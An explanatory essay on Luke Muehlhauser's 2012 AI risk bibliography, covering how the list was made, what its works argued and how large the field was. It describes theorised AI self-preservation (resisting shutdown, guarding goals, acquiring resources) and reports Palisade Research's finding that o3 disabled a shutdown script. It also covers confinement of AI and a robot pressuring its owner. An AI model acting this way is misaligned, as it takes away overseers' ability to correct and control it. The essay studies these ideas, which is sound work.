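# Luke Muehlhauser's "AI Risk Bibliography 2012" and the field it recorded

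## What is the AI Risk Bibliography 2012, and how was it made?

*AI Risk Bibliography 2012* is a ten-page list of 89 writings on the danger that artificial intelligence could end human civilization. Luke Muehlhauser compiled it while he was executive director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, and MIRI still files the bibliography among its working papers. The entries range from an 1863 newspaper article to papers that were in press when Muehlhauser made the list.

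Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its staff wrote that the worry behind the Institute was that somebody may build an AI in the next hundred years that can make its own advanced robots. They said such a system could displace humanity without meaning any harm, by using up the carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need to live.

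For twelve years the Institute put most of its effort into what Muehlhauser called movement-building, which included running a conference, the Singularity Summit, and supporting the discussion site LessWrong. It produced little academic work. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a 2012 LessWrong post, lists five peer-reviewed publications from 2000 to 2011 by the Institute's research fellows and research associates (who were formally affiliated but not on staff), with eight more expected in 2012. Publishing delays pushed four of those eight into 2013, but four other papers brought the 2012 total back to eight.

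Muehlhauser ran the Institute from 2011 to 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Early in that period he was also working on a survey of proposals for dealing with superhuman AI, according to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*. The bibliography may have begun as a reading list for that survey.

The titles on the list share a few terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can solve problems in many domains at or above human level. "Intelligence explosion" is the mathematician I. J. Good's phrase for what might follow. Good argued in 1959 that people could have a capable enough machine design a better one, which could design a better one still, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for an advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity and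 stay so as it improves itself. Machine ethics is the academic study of how to make machines act morally, and it deals mostly with present or near-future systems.

### The rules of the list

Muehlhauser defined AI risk as the risk of AI-related events that could end human civilization. This excludes biased software, lost jobs and ordinary accidents, however serious. The definition is slightly broader than "existential risk", a term that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined and the Institute's newsletter reserved for the destruction of the whole species. An event that killed 99 percent of people would not be existential in that sense, but it might well end civilization.

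Muehlhauser first posted the list on LessWrong as *AI risk bibliography draft*, with a short note on what belonged in it. A work had to contain an "extended analysis" of AI risk, covering either how likely the danger was or possible solutions. He allowed some exceptions among the earliest sources, which is presumably why the list begins with "Darwin among the Machines", Samuel Butler's 1863 article for the Christchurch *Press*.

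Muehlhauser didn't define "extended", so what counted was up to him. The entries give some idea of how he applied the word. Where only part of a book was relevant, he often listed a single chapter, such as chapter 12 of Daniel Crevier's history of AI, chapter 8 of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and chapter 26 of the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

Muehlhauser deliberately left out most of the machine ethics literature. He included an article on machine ethics only if it explicitly discussed the subject in the context of AI as an existential risk. He did not apply this rule strictly. The draft includes *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, and Laszlo Versenyi's "Can Robots Be Moral?" (1974), though he may have included Versenyi's paper as an early source.

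The entries are listed by year, so readers can see the subject grow. The draft has ten entries for the 130 years up to 1993 and 32 for 2010 onward, including works still in press.

Muehlhauser explained elsewhere that spring why chronology mattered to him. On 31 March 2012 he posted a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, and the programmer Wei Dai objected that scholarship about who first thought of what did little to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, replied that the history showed how many people had been involved, which could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help estimate how often people arrive at these ideas independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea he had not met before, but reported that he had not.

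Muehlhauser said his reading in the older literature had turned up nothing new for the Institute's thinking. If the same was true of the bibliography, its early entries are there more as a record of precedent than as material to work from.

### Earlier lists

At least two people had tried something similar before, and Muehlhauser himself was probably the third.

In October 2010 Joshua Fox, who co-wrote three of the works on the 2012 list, posted an informal bibliography of 22 items online. He called the field "new and small" and wanted to favour academic work, but noted that much of the best writing existed only in informal forums. Muehlhauser's draft includes 13 of Fox's items, plus five works that readers suggested in the comments on the post, among them Good's 1965 paper on the first ultraintelligent machine.

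Another comment there came from someone who had made a more thorough bibliography of Friendly AI and promised to keep it updated. The comment linked to commonsenseatheism.com, which the wiki biography *Luke Muehlhauser* identifies as Muehlhauser's now-defunct blog, so the longer list was almost certainly his. If so, he began a forerunner of the 2012 bibliography before he ran the Institute.

Muehlhauser acknowledged a different model, a list of writings on global catastrophic risk that Seth Baum, later a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had finished on 12 July 2011. Baum (2011), in *Bibliography*, gathered 115 entries from a literature scattered across places that had little contact with each other. He wanted a single list to help researchers and move them toward a more unified field. He also wanted to answer people who thought there was not much literature, since in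 his experience they often underestimated how much existed.

Muehlhauser's introduction closely follows Baum's. Baum's subject was the worldwide danger from "events that would significantly harm or even end civilization". Muehlhauser added "AI-related" before "events", changed "would" to "could", and kept only the end of civilization. Both men set a rule for what to include but allowed exceptions, conceded that they had probably missed some literature, and asked readers to send in what was missing.

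Baum's list and Muehlhauser's draft hardly overlap. Baum wanted general discussions and left out most works on any single danger, which excluded nearly everything written about AI. Only Bostrom's "Existential Risks" of 2002 appears in the same form on both lists. Two books appear whole on Baum's list and as single chapters on Muehlhauser's: Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*, and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

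Baum's second purpose, to show that the literature was bigger than people thought, is a reason to count generously. The Singularity Institute had the same reason when it followed his model, since it had produced only five peer-reviewed papers in its first twelve years. Muehlhauser did limit the list by requiring extended analysis and excluding machine ethics, which could easily have supplied more entries. But he didn't restrict the type of publication, and the draft includes unpublished manuscripts, a blog post and a conference abstract. Its length is therefore a poor measure of how much work had passed academic review.

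### From the draft to the final list

The draft gives the dates when several web pages were last checked. These run from 26 March to 7 April 2012, so work on the draft overlapped with work on the timeline of early ideas, and the two share much of their material. Of the draft's ten entries up to 1993, all but Crevier's chapter also appear in the timeline. The draft leaves out the novels and plays that Muehlhauser had discussed in the timeline.

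Muehlhauser wrote in the comments on the timeline that research and editing assistants had done most of the work on it and on the post before it. The Institute also had a group of remote collaborators that spring, who were moving its papers to a new template and searching the literature for predictions about AI. Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, built a database of 257 such predictions by systematic search. Because the Institute had people used to searching old publications for mentions of AI, the bibliography is less likely to rest only on what Muehlhauser remembered reading.

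The draft went up on LessWrong no earlier than 7 April, the latest date in it. According to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), Muehlhauser published the bibliography that month, so readers had about three weeks at most to suggest additions before the first publication. One reader mostly enjoyed Butler's remark about a fertile union between two steam engines. Another asked why there was no link to the draft of a forthcoming chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then noticed that Muehlhauser hadn't linked to the draft of his own paper either, but neither reader's comment named a missing work.

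The final PDF has a last-modified date of 29 May 2013, more than a year after April 2012, and the Institute had changed considerably in that time. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organization. Its work on rationality training had already moved to the new Center for Applied Rationality. Muehlhauser told supporters that the mission was "Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", and that a much larger share of the money raised in 2013 would go to research.

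The sale also meant that the Institute had to change its name, because the buyer wanted to avoid confusion between two organizations with "Singularity" in their titles. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January, and a redesigned website followed in February. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) explained that the design reflected the move to technical research, with the research and the research advisors prominent on the home page.

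The bibliography fits this turn better than it fits the years of conferences, because an organization that wants academics to take up its problem needs references they can cite. Another project from late 2012 fits it too. The Institute updated more than 120 pages of the LessWrong wiki, partly so that authors could write short scholarly articles without explaining every idea from the beginning.

The file was last modified long after it was published, which makes the date in the title less exact. Either a new name or a new template would have been reason enough to reissue the file, but entries could also have been added at any time up to May 2013. The list shows the field as it was in 2012, possibly with some later edits.

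The list grew from 82 entries in the draft to 89 in the final version, as Muehlhauser added eight works and removed one. Two of the additions, by Whitby (1996) and Gubrud (1997), add to the sparse record of the 1990s. The others are one by Geraci from 2010, four from 2012 by Heylighen, Miller, Jonatas Müller and Pearce, and Muehlhauser's own piece on the "Hidden Utility Function".

The missing work is "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon. Muehlhauser gives no reason for the removal in the final list, and it is odd because the chapter clearly met the rules. MIRI's publications page still lists it, and Muehlhauser had put it first among the core readings in the opening post of his 2012 series on strategy, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, so he is very unlikely to have decided that it didn't belong.

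A clerical slip is the more likely explanation. The draft lists a second chapter by Muehlhauser for the same book, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", written with Louie Helm. It came out in 2013 as "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". After the title was updated, the list would have had two entries with the same first author, book and first two words, and an editor removing duplicates could easily have deleted one. This is a guess, but it doesn't assume that Muehlhauser changed his mind.

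## What did the listed writings argue?

Most of the listed writings address a single argument. Machines may quickly surpass people, and a machine that did so could do enormous damage without malice, so people should work out beforehand what it ought to aim at. Some of the writings defend a step in this argument, some attack one, and a smaller number propose what to do.

### Why machines might surpass people quickly

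Good gave the argument its classic form in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and people would never need to invent anything again.

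Later writers often leave out Good's closing condition, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control (the fuller quotation is on Bookmate). Good was also more hopeful than many of his successors on the list, and wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early (quoted on organism.earth).

Forty-five years later, in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's paragraph as premises that opponents could dispute one at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were that AI would exist within centuries, that AI+ would follow within decades, and that AI++ would follow within decades after that.

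Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that might prevent superintelligence.

He had two arguments for the first premise. One was that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on people reaching AI by a method they can easily improve. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms usually qualify. Brain simulation may not, because a more accurate simulation would not be more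 intelligent than the brain it copies.

Chalmers's third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. This result depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on), intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

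Chalmers called this thesis his most crucial assumption and thought it was perhaps the most promising one for an opponent to attack. He answered the worry about diminishing returns by arguing that small differences between people already make large differences to what they design. Turing, for example, came up with the computer, while the average person comes up with nothing important. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Turing worked when computing was new, and diminishing returns set in later, once people have made the easy discoveries. In 2024 Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raised the related objection that good ideas become harder to find as research advances.

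Chalmers expected a different obstacle to be more likely, which was that people or the machines might choose not to build successors. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to the commentaries a journal had published on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on proportionality.

He also showed that the argument works without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. It requires only that some capacity, such as programming, amplifies itself and that a capacity people care about increases with it. Whether a given capacity would increase in this way is an open question, since better programming might improve science without increasing wisdom.

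In "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out" (2012), the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a body and its interactions with the world, so a program confined to a computer could not become superintelligent by thinking alone. He expected superhuman intelligence to come from a "global brain", a network of people and machines working together. His objection is a good one against a sealed-off AI, but it has much less force against an AI with sensors, robots or an internet connection.

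### Why they might be dangerous without malice

Chalmers left open whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. The case for danger, which comes mostly from Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, doesn't require a machine to hate anyone. Yudkowsky's best-known version, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else," appears in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, presented "The Basic AI Drives" in Memphis in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his ten-minute version, is about a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to improve its own software, because it will play better from then on. But a careless change might alter its goal, so it also has a reason to study itself closely and state the goal explicitly. Omohundro thought the robot would end up with a utility function, which gives each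 outcome a number for how desirable it is.

He based this on the expected utility theorem from economics. An agent that doesn't behave as if it were maximizing expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles forever. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to find such flaws in itself and remove them. Bostrom (2012) later qualified this in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that an agent may do better to keep its inconsistencies if it expects to meet no one who can exploit them.

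The remaining drives follow from having a goal at all. The robot would guard its utility function, because it would play less chess if its goal changed. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, and it would gather space, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. Carl Shulman, whose own work is on the list, suggested one odd exception. An agent might deter its rivals by deliberately giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and letting the rivals see this.

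Bostrom quotes Omohundro's definition of drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The argument is therefore about how systems behave by default, and it leaves open whether designers can counteract the drives. It covers only systems that choose actions by predicting their effects on the world. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that very intelligent people still resisted the argument about shutdown, although his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

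Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro's argument on the grounds that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. A chess program searches through moves, and unplugging the computer isn't a move. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but it doesn't apply to a system that can act on the computer it runs on. In 2025 Palisade Research tested language models that could do this and reported, in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, that OpenAI's o3 often disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks. The model may just have learned in training to get past obstacles, but the shutdown was still an obstacle to its task, which is the reason Omohundro had given for why a system would resist being shut down.

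Omohundro's drives are supposed to appear whatever the goal is. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed some minor exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

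This is a claim about logical possibility. It implies that a machine clever enough to surpass people isn't necessarily good. It gives no estimate of how likely a real machine is to have a strange goal, and Bostrom noted that it doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to build into a machine.

The physicist Frank Tipler defended that inference in "Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity" (2012), arguing that science and rationality have a built-in ethical system that would stop AIs from destroying humanity even if they wished to. Bostrom's paper already contains a reply. Even if moral facts exist and motivate every fully rational agent who understands them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts. To answer this objection, Tipler would have to show that such a machine is impossible.

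In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel, who founded the AGI conference series, discussed the goal of turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel agreed that an intelligent system could have this goal, and he separated goals from methods in his own AGI work, but he still felt the goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Muehlhauser was right by the definitions they were both using, but Goertzel's real complaint was that those definitions left something out.

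In his other thesis, instrumental convergence, Bostrom restated Omohundro's idea more carefully. Some intermediate aims would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. Modest goals don't necessarily prevent this. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't set back anything it cared about.

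The thesis doesn't make behaviour easy to predict in detail, since a superintelligence might find means nobody had thought of. It also doesn't apply equally in every situation. An agent that lacks the technology to expand easily, or has rivals as powerful as itself, may find that grabbing resources isn't worthwhile.

The economist Robin Hanson dissented in "Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict" (2012). He accepted that minds would become vastly more capable within centuries and that the more and less capable would come into conflict, but he thought such conflicts were common between generations and saw little special about this one. His comparison with generations works best if many AIs improve gradually, and fits badly if one machine quickly outgrows everyone else, because children take years to grow up and learn much of what they value from their parents.

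Mark Waser, an AI researcher, argued in "Rational Universal Benevolence" (2011) that there was a simpler route to benevolence than Friendly AI. He drew on game theory and evolutionary ethics, which both give intelligent agents reasons to cooperate. Those reasons are strongest among agents that can reward and punish one another. Bostrom pointed out that a machine calculating the digits of pi might cooperate as long as that served its goal, then turn on humanity once it expected that doing so would get it more digits. Waser could avoid this problem by making benevolence the final goal, but then someone would have to define benevolence exactly.

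Yudkowsky's main contribution was to explain why that is so hard. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) starts with anthropomorphism. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human minds are so alike. Yudkowsky thought two AI designs, however, might have less in common than a person and a petunia. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) described an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people retold stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole earth. They tended to treat the computer as if it had human limits.

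He stated the thesis about values most fully in "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures" (2011). He argued that no short rule captures what people value, and that a future shaped by goals that lack the detail of human values would be worthless, even to people with very broad tastes. Leaving out a single value could make it so. For example, a machine with nothing like boredom might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated endlessly.

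Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tested existing moral theories by imagining a "Golem Genie" that enforces any principle it is given literally and across the whole universe. If the principle is to maximize pleasure, the genie fills space with tiny minds that each run one pleasant moment in a loop. If it is to minimize suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. If it is to satisfy human desires, rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground may be easier than building a utopia. J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, had hoped that intelligent machines would be more moral than people, partly because crime among humans falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this correlation may depend on human minds and societies, which makes it weak evidence about machines.

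The examples show that nobody knows how to write down what people value, but they don't prove that a machine can't learn it. Even a machine that understood human values could pursue something else, so teaching it those values would solve only part of the problem.

### The proposed remedies

Several listed papers discuss whether people could keep a superhuman AI confined to a sealed computer, and they mostly treat confinement as a way to gain time. According to the abstract in *Three new papers on AI risk*, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox also rejected limits on behaviour as a solution. They called for systems that provably keep human-friendly values while improving themselves.

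Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) tried to give an AI human values without listing them. The first superhuman AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, then act where those wishes agreed. The extrapolation is meant to correct mistakes. For example, someone who asks for box A because they think it holds a diamond presumably wants box B if the diamond is actually there.

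Yudkowsky did not show that the improved wishes would agree on much. Waser complained that the scheme relied on an algorithm nobody had discovered, and that it staked humanity's whole future on a single untested approach.

Goertzel's rival proposal, "Coherent Aggregated Volition" (2010), starts from people's current goals and beliefs. The machine would look for a single set that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and as close as possible to what everyone already thinks. This avoids guessing what people would be like if they were wiser, but it also preserves more of their present errors, and in 1800 such a machine would probably have found considerable support for slavery.

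Daniel Dewey, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, took a more mathematical approach in "Learning What to Value" (2011). He began with reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to maximize a reward signal. A capable enough machine could get more reward by taking control of the signal than by doing what its designers wanted. Designers could write a utility function by hand instead, but they would have to get it right. Dewey proposed giving the machine many candidate functions and a way of judging which is correct. In simplified notation, the value of an action *a* is:

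V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* is a complete history of what the machine does and observes, and P(h | a) is the chance of that history if the machine takes action *a*. U(h) is the score a candidate function U gives the history, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given that history. For each action, the machine adds up the scores, weighted by both probabilities, and it picks the action with the highest total.

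A household robot might be unsure whether its owner wants clean floors now (probability 0.6) or silence (0.4). Vacuuming scores 10 under the function that favors clean floors and −20 under the one that favors silence. Doing nothing scores 0 and 5, respectively.

- If the robot vacuums, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it does nothing, the value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.
- If it asks first, at a cost of 1 point, and then does what the owner prefers, the value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.

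So the robot asks. A robot that simply adopted the likelier function would start vacuuming and see no reason to ask.

The designers must still specify P(U | h), the rule for judging which function is right. In the example, the robot scores 9 if the owner says "vacuum" and only 4 if the owner asks for silence. If the rule accepted any answer at face value, the robot would gain by pressing the owner to say "vacuum". The rule would have to give no weight to an answer obtained this way, because it would not be evidence of what the owner wanted.

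Goertzel also proposed putting off the problem. In "Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better ..." (2012) he described a mildly superhuman AI with worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would prevent dangerous technology, help to end disease and scarcity, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within about 200 years. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. Omohundro had already considered a machine with a revulsion against modifying itself, and expected it to find a way around this, perhaps by building another machine to do the work. Building the Nanny would require at least a partial solution to the problem it was meant to postpone, and people would have to trust it with its powers until it handed them over.

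In "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" (2009), Shulman argued that a state that expects the first superhuman AI to bring a decisive military advantage has a reason to hurry and neglect safety. But a machine that escaped control would threaten every side, so rivals also have a reason to agree on limits, if they can verify that the others comply. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, their consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent such research, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

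## How small was the field, and who wrote its literature?

Fifty-six people wrote the 89 entries on the final list, and eight of them wrote or co-wrote 40. Bostrom and Goertzel have seven entries each. Hall, Yudkowsky and Shulman have five each, and Good, Hanson and Muehlhauser have four each. Those figures add up to 41 because they count a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky twice. The other 48 wrote the remaining 49 entries or co-wrote entries with one of the eight.

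Fifty-six is still too high as a count of people working on the subject in 2012. Butler and Good were dead by then. Chalmers, Posner and Hanson had careers in philosophy, law and economics, and AI risk was a sideline for each.

Muehlhauser himself gave a much lower number on Reddit in August 2012, saying there were "fewer than 5 full-time researchers" doing serious technical work on Friendly AI. He meant mathematical work of the kind done at the Singularity Institute and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which he explicitly distinguished from most of the philosophy in machine ethics. A good part of his own bibliography wouldn't count by that standard. He had a reason to stress how few such researchers there were, because he ran an organization that was asking for money to hire more, but nothing in the bibliography suggests that he was far off.

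### When and where the works appeared

| Entries on the final list | Number |
|---|---|
| **By date** | |
| Before 2000 | 17 |
| 2000 to 2004 | 14 |
| 2005 to 2009 | 21 |
| 2010 on, including works in press | 37 |
| **By type of publication** | |
| Journal pieces | 17 |
| Conference papers | 16 |
| Book chapters | 15 |
| Books | 11 |
| Unpublished manuscripts | 9 |
| Self-published web pieces | 8 |
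| Singularity Institute reports | 7 |
| Magazine or newspaper pieces | 5 |
| IBM lecture (Good, 1959) | 1 |
| **Total, counted either way** | **89** |

The number of entries rose by half, from 14 in the first five years of the century to 21 in the next five. In a later post on MIRI's blog about the size of the AI field, Jonah Sinick and a co-author used Microsoft's academic search engine to estimate that AI publications as a whole also grew by about 50 percent every five years between 1995 and 2010. On these figures, AI risk took up no larger a share of AI writing in the second five years than in the first.

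After 2009, the list grew from four entries a year to about 12, with the last 37 entries covering roughly three years. Some of the increase is because Muehlhauser included works in press and because recent papers are easier to find than old ones. But a threefold increase is probably too large for these effects to explain fully.

One journal and one conference series supplied 12 of the list's 33 journal and conference papers. Six of the 17 journal pieces appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, mainly because it published Chalmers's 2010 paper and then a set of commentaries on it, including Hanson's and Tipler's. *Minds and Machines* came next, with three. Six of the 16 conference papers come from Goertzel's AGI conferences, including Dewey's on learning values and Yudkowsky's on the complexity of values.

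Twenty-four entries, more than a quarter of the list, had no outside publisher. These are the Institute's own reports, the manuscripts and the web pieces. They include some of the list's most influential items, such as Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition".

None of the 89 comes from a main machine learning conference. The one mainstream AI text is Russell and Norvig's textbook, and even that is connected to the Institute. Its third edition, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Students worldwide used the book, so the mention probably reached more future AI researchers than anything else on the list.

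Sinick's post gives a rough idea of the size of mainstream AI. Microsoft's search engine listed about 260,000 authors, 106 journals and 361 "top conferences" in the field. The bibliography has 56 authors, or about one for every 4,600 in Microsoft's database. The 260,000 figure is inflated because the database included anyone with a publication in the field, and Sinick thought publication counts were a better guide to the amount of research than author counts. The post also puts the membership of one professional society, the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, at about 7,000, or about 125 members for every author in the bibliography. Many of the 56 were not AI researchers.

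### How many of the entries came from the Institute?

About 23 of the 89 entries have a tie to the Singularity Institute. An entry counts if the Institute published it, or if at least one of its authors was on the Institute's staff or a research associate there before December 2012, even if that author joined after writing it. The chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore counts, although Bostrom worked at Oxford.

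Yudkowsky, Shulman and Muehlhauser account for 14 of the 23. Most of the other nine depend on research associates, who had only a loose tie to the Institute. Associates drew no salary, according to *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, a LessWrong post. The Institute helped them in smaller ways, such as paying for travel to conferences where they presented relevant work. The program brought in additional research at almost no cost, but associates such as Joshua Fox did not work for the Institute in the ordinary sense.

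Two people could change the total considerably. Bill Hibbard, a retired computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has three entries, and counting them brings the total to 26. The Singularity Institute announced him as a research associate in December 2012, after Muehlhauser first published the list but five months before the PDF was last modified.

Goertzel is harder to classify. He held the title of research director at the Institute from 2007 to 2010, which would normally make him staff. But his work there was confined to OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI, and he disagreed with the Institute about the need for Friendly AI, so the count of 23 excludes him. Including everyone who once held a title there could add as many as seven entries, bringing the Institute's share to a third of the list or more.

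Whichever total is used, this is the Institute's share of a list that the Institute made. Its share of the whole literature was probably somewhat smaller, because Muehlhauser knew his colleagues' unpublished manuscripts and reports better than other people's.

### The Institute's peer-reviewed papers

The Institute's academic record is easier to check, because its tally on LessWrong lists every peer-reviewed paper. Yudkowsky wrote four of the five from 2000 to 2011, and Dewey wrote the other. Two of Yudkowsky's papers were not mainly about AI risk. "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" is about how a mind might work, and "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" is about how people misjudge disasters of every kind. That leaves three peer-reviewed papers mainly about AI risk, the Institute's central subject, in its first 12 years.

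Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than they had published in all earlier years combined. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), he wrote that MIRI's peer-reviewed output for 2012 had exceeded that of all its earlier years, though he acknowledged in brackets that some of the papers had slipped into 2013. He no longer mentioned associates.

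Whether the claim is true depends on who counts as MIRI:

| Whose papers | 2000–2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellows and associates | 5 | 8 |
| The same, without Hibbard | 5 | 6 |
| Research fellows only | 4 | 4 |
| Research fellows only, leaving out papers from before they were hired | 4 | 2 |

The first row supports the boast, even after the delays. But two of its eight papers are Hibbard's, both written before he became an associate, and without them the margin is a single paper. One of the two, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", had just won a $1,000 prize that the Institute offered for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI at that winter's conference in Oxford. The Institute made Hibbard an associate the same month it gave him the prize, then included the paper in its own output. That is a generous way to count, though not an improper one, since the tally openly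 lists each paper and its authors.

The last two rows depend on how one counts the papers of Kaj Sotala, a researcher in Helsinki. He wrote or co-wrote three of the four papers by fellows in 2012, but the Institute did not hire him as a fellow until late in the year. Two of his papers came out before then, so an earlier version of the tally left them out of the staff's total. By the strictest count, the staff published two peer-reviewed papers in 2012, half as many as in the previous 12 years. The boast is wrong if it refers only to the Institute's employees, though it is fair for its wider network.

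For one of those two, Stuart Armstrong and Sotala used the Institute's database of AI predictions to test whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive in about 15 to 25 years. The Institute's newsletter reported their results in December 2012, but it now carries a note that the findings rest on an error in the dataset, so the work has lost most of its value.

In the same newsletter, the Singularity Institute claimed more than 30 research papers since its founding. It counted 13 peer-reviewed papers, even with Hibbard's included, so fewer than half of its papers had been peer-reviewed. That matches the bibliography, which lists more of the Institute's own reports than pieces from any single journal.

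The field was small enough for one person to keep track of. In November 2012 Muehlhauser listed 17 forthcoming works on AI risk. He also listed 26 that he wanted somebody to write, so he could name more gaps in the literature than papers on the way. To list forthcoming papers, he needed their authors to tell him what they were working on, and he evidently knew most of them. He will have missed work by people outside his circle, but it is hard to imagine anyone attempting such a list for machine learning as a whole.

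### How large is the field now?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed recent estimate of how many people work in the field, about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Only four of the 70 technical groups in the analysis existed in 2012: the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and Roman Yampolskiy's one-person effort. The first two had stopped technical research by the end of 2024.

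Its author estimated each group's size from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". Readers thought several figures were too low. One pointed out that the estimates for past years had risen with every revision, and suggested that the real current total might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate.

The analysis is least reliable for the early years. It gives every group its present size from the day it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. For 2015, the model estimates about 50 people in the field, but one reader who had been in it that year remembered at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. At the fitted growth rate of 21 percent a year, the 604 technical researchers in 2025 would have grown from about 50 in 2012, ten times the number Muehlhauser gave at the time. The gap comes partly from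 the model and partly from his strict idea of what counted as serious technical work. The number of technical researchers has therefore grown at least twelvefold since 2012, and perhaps more than a hundredfold.

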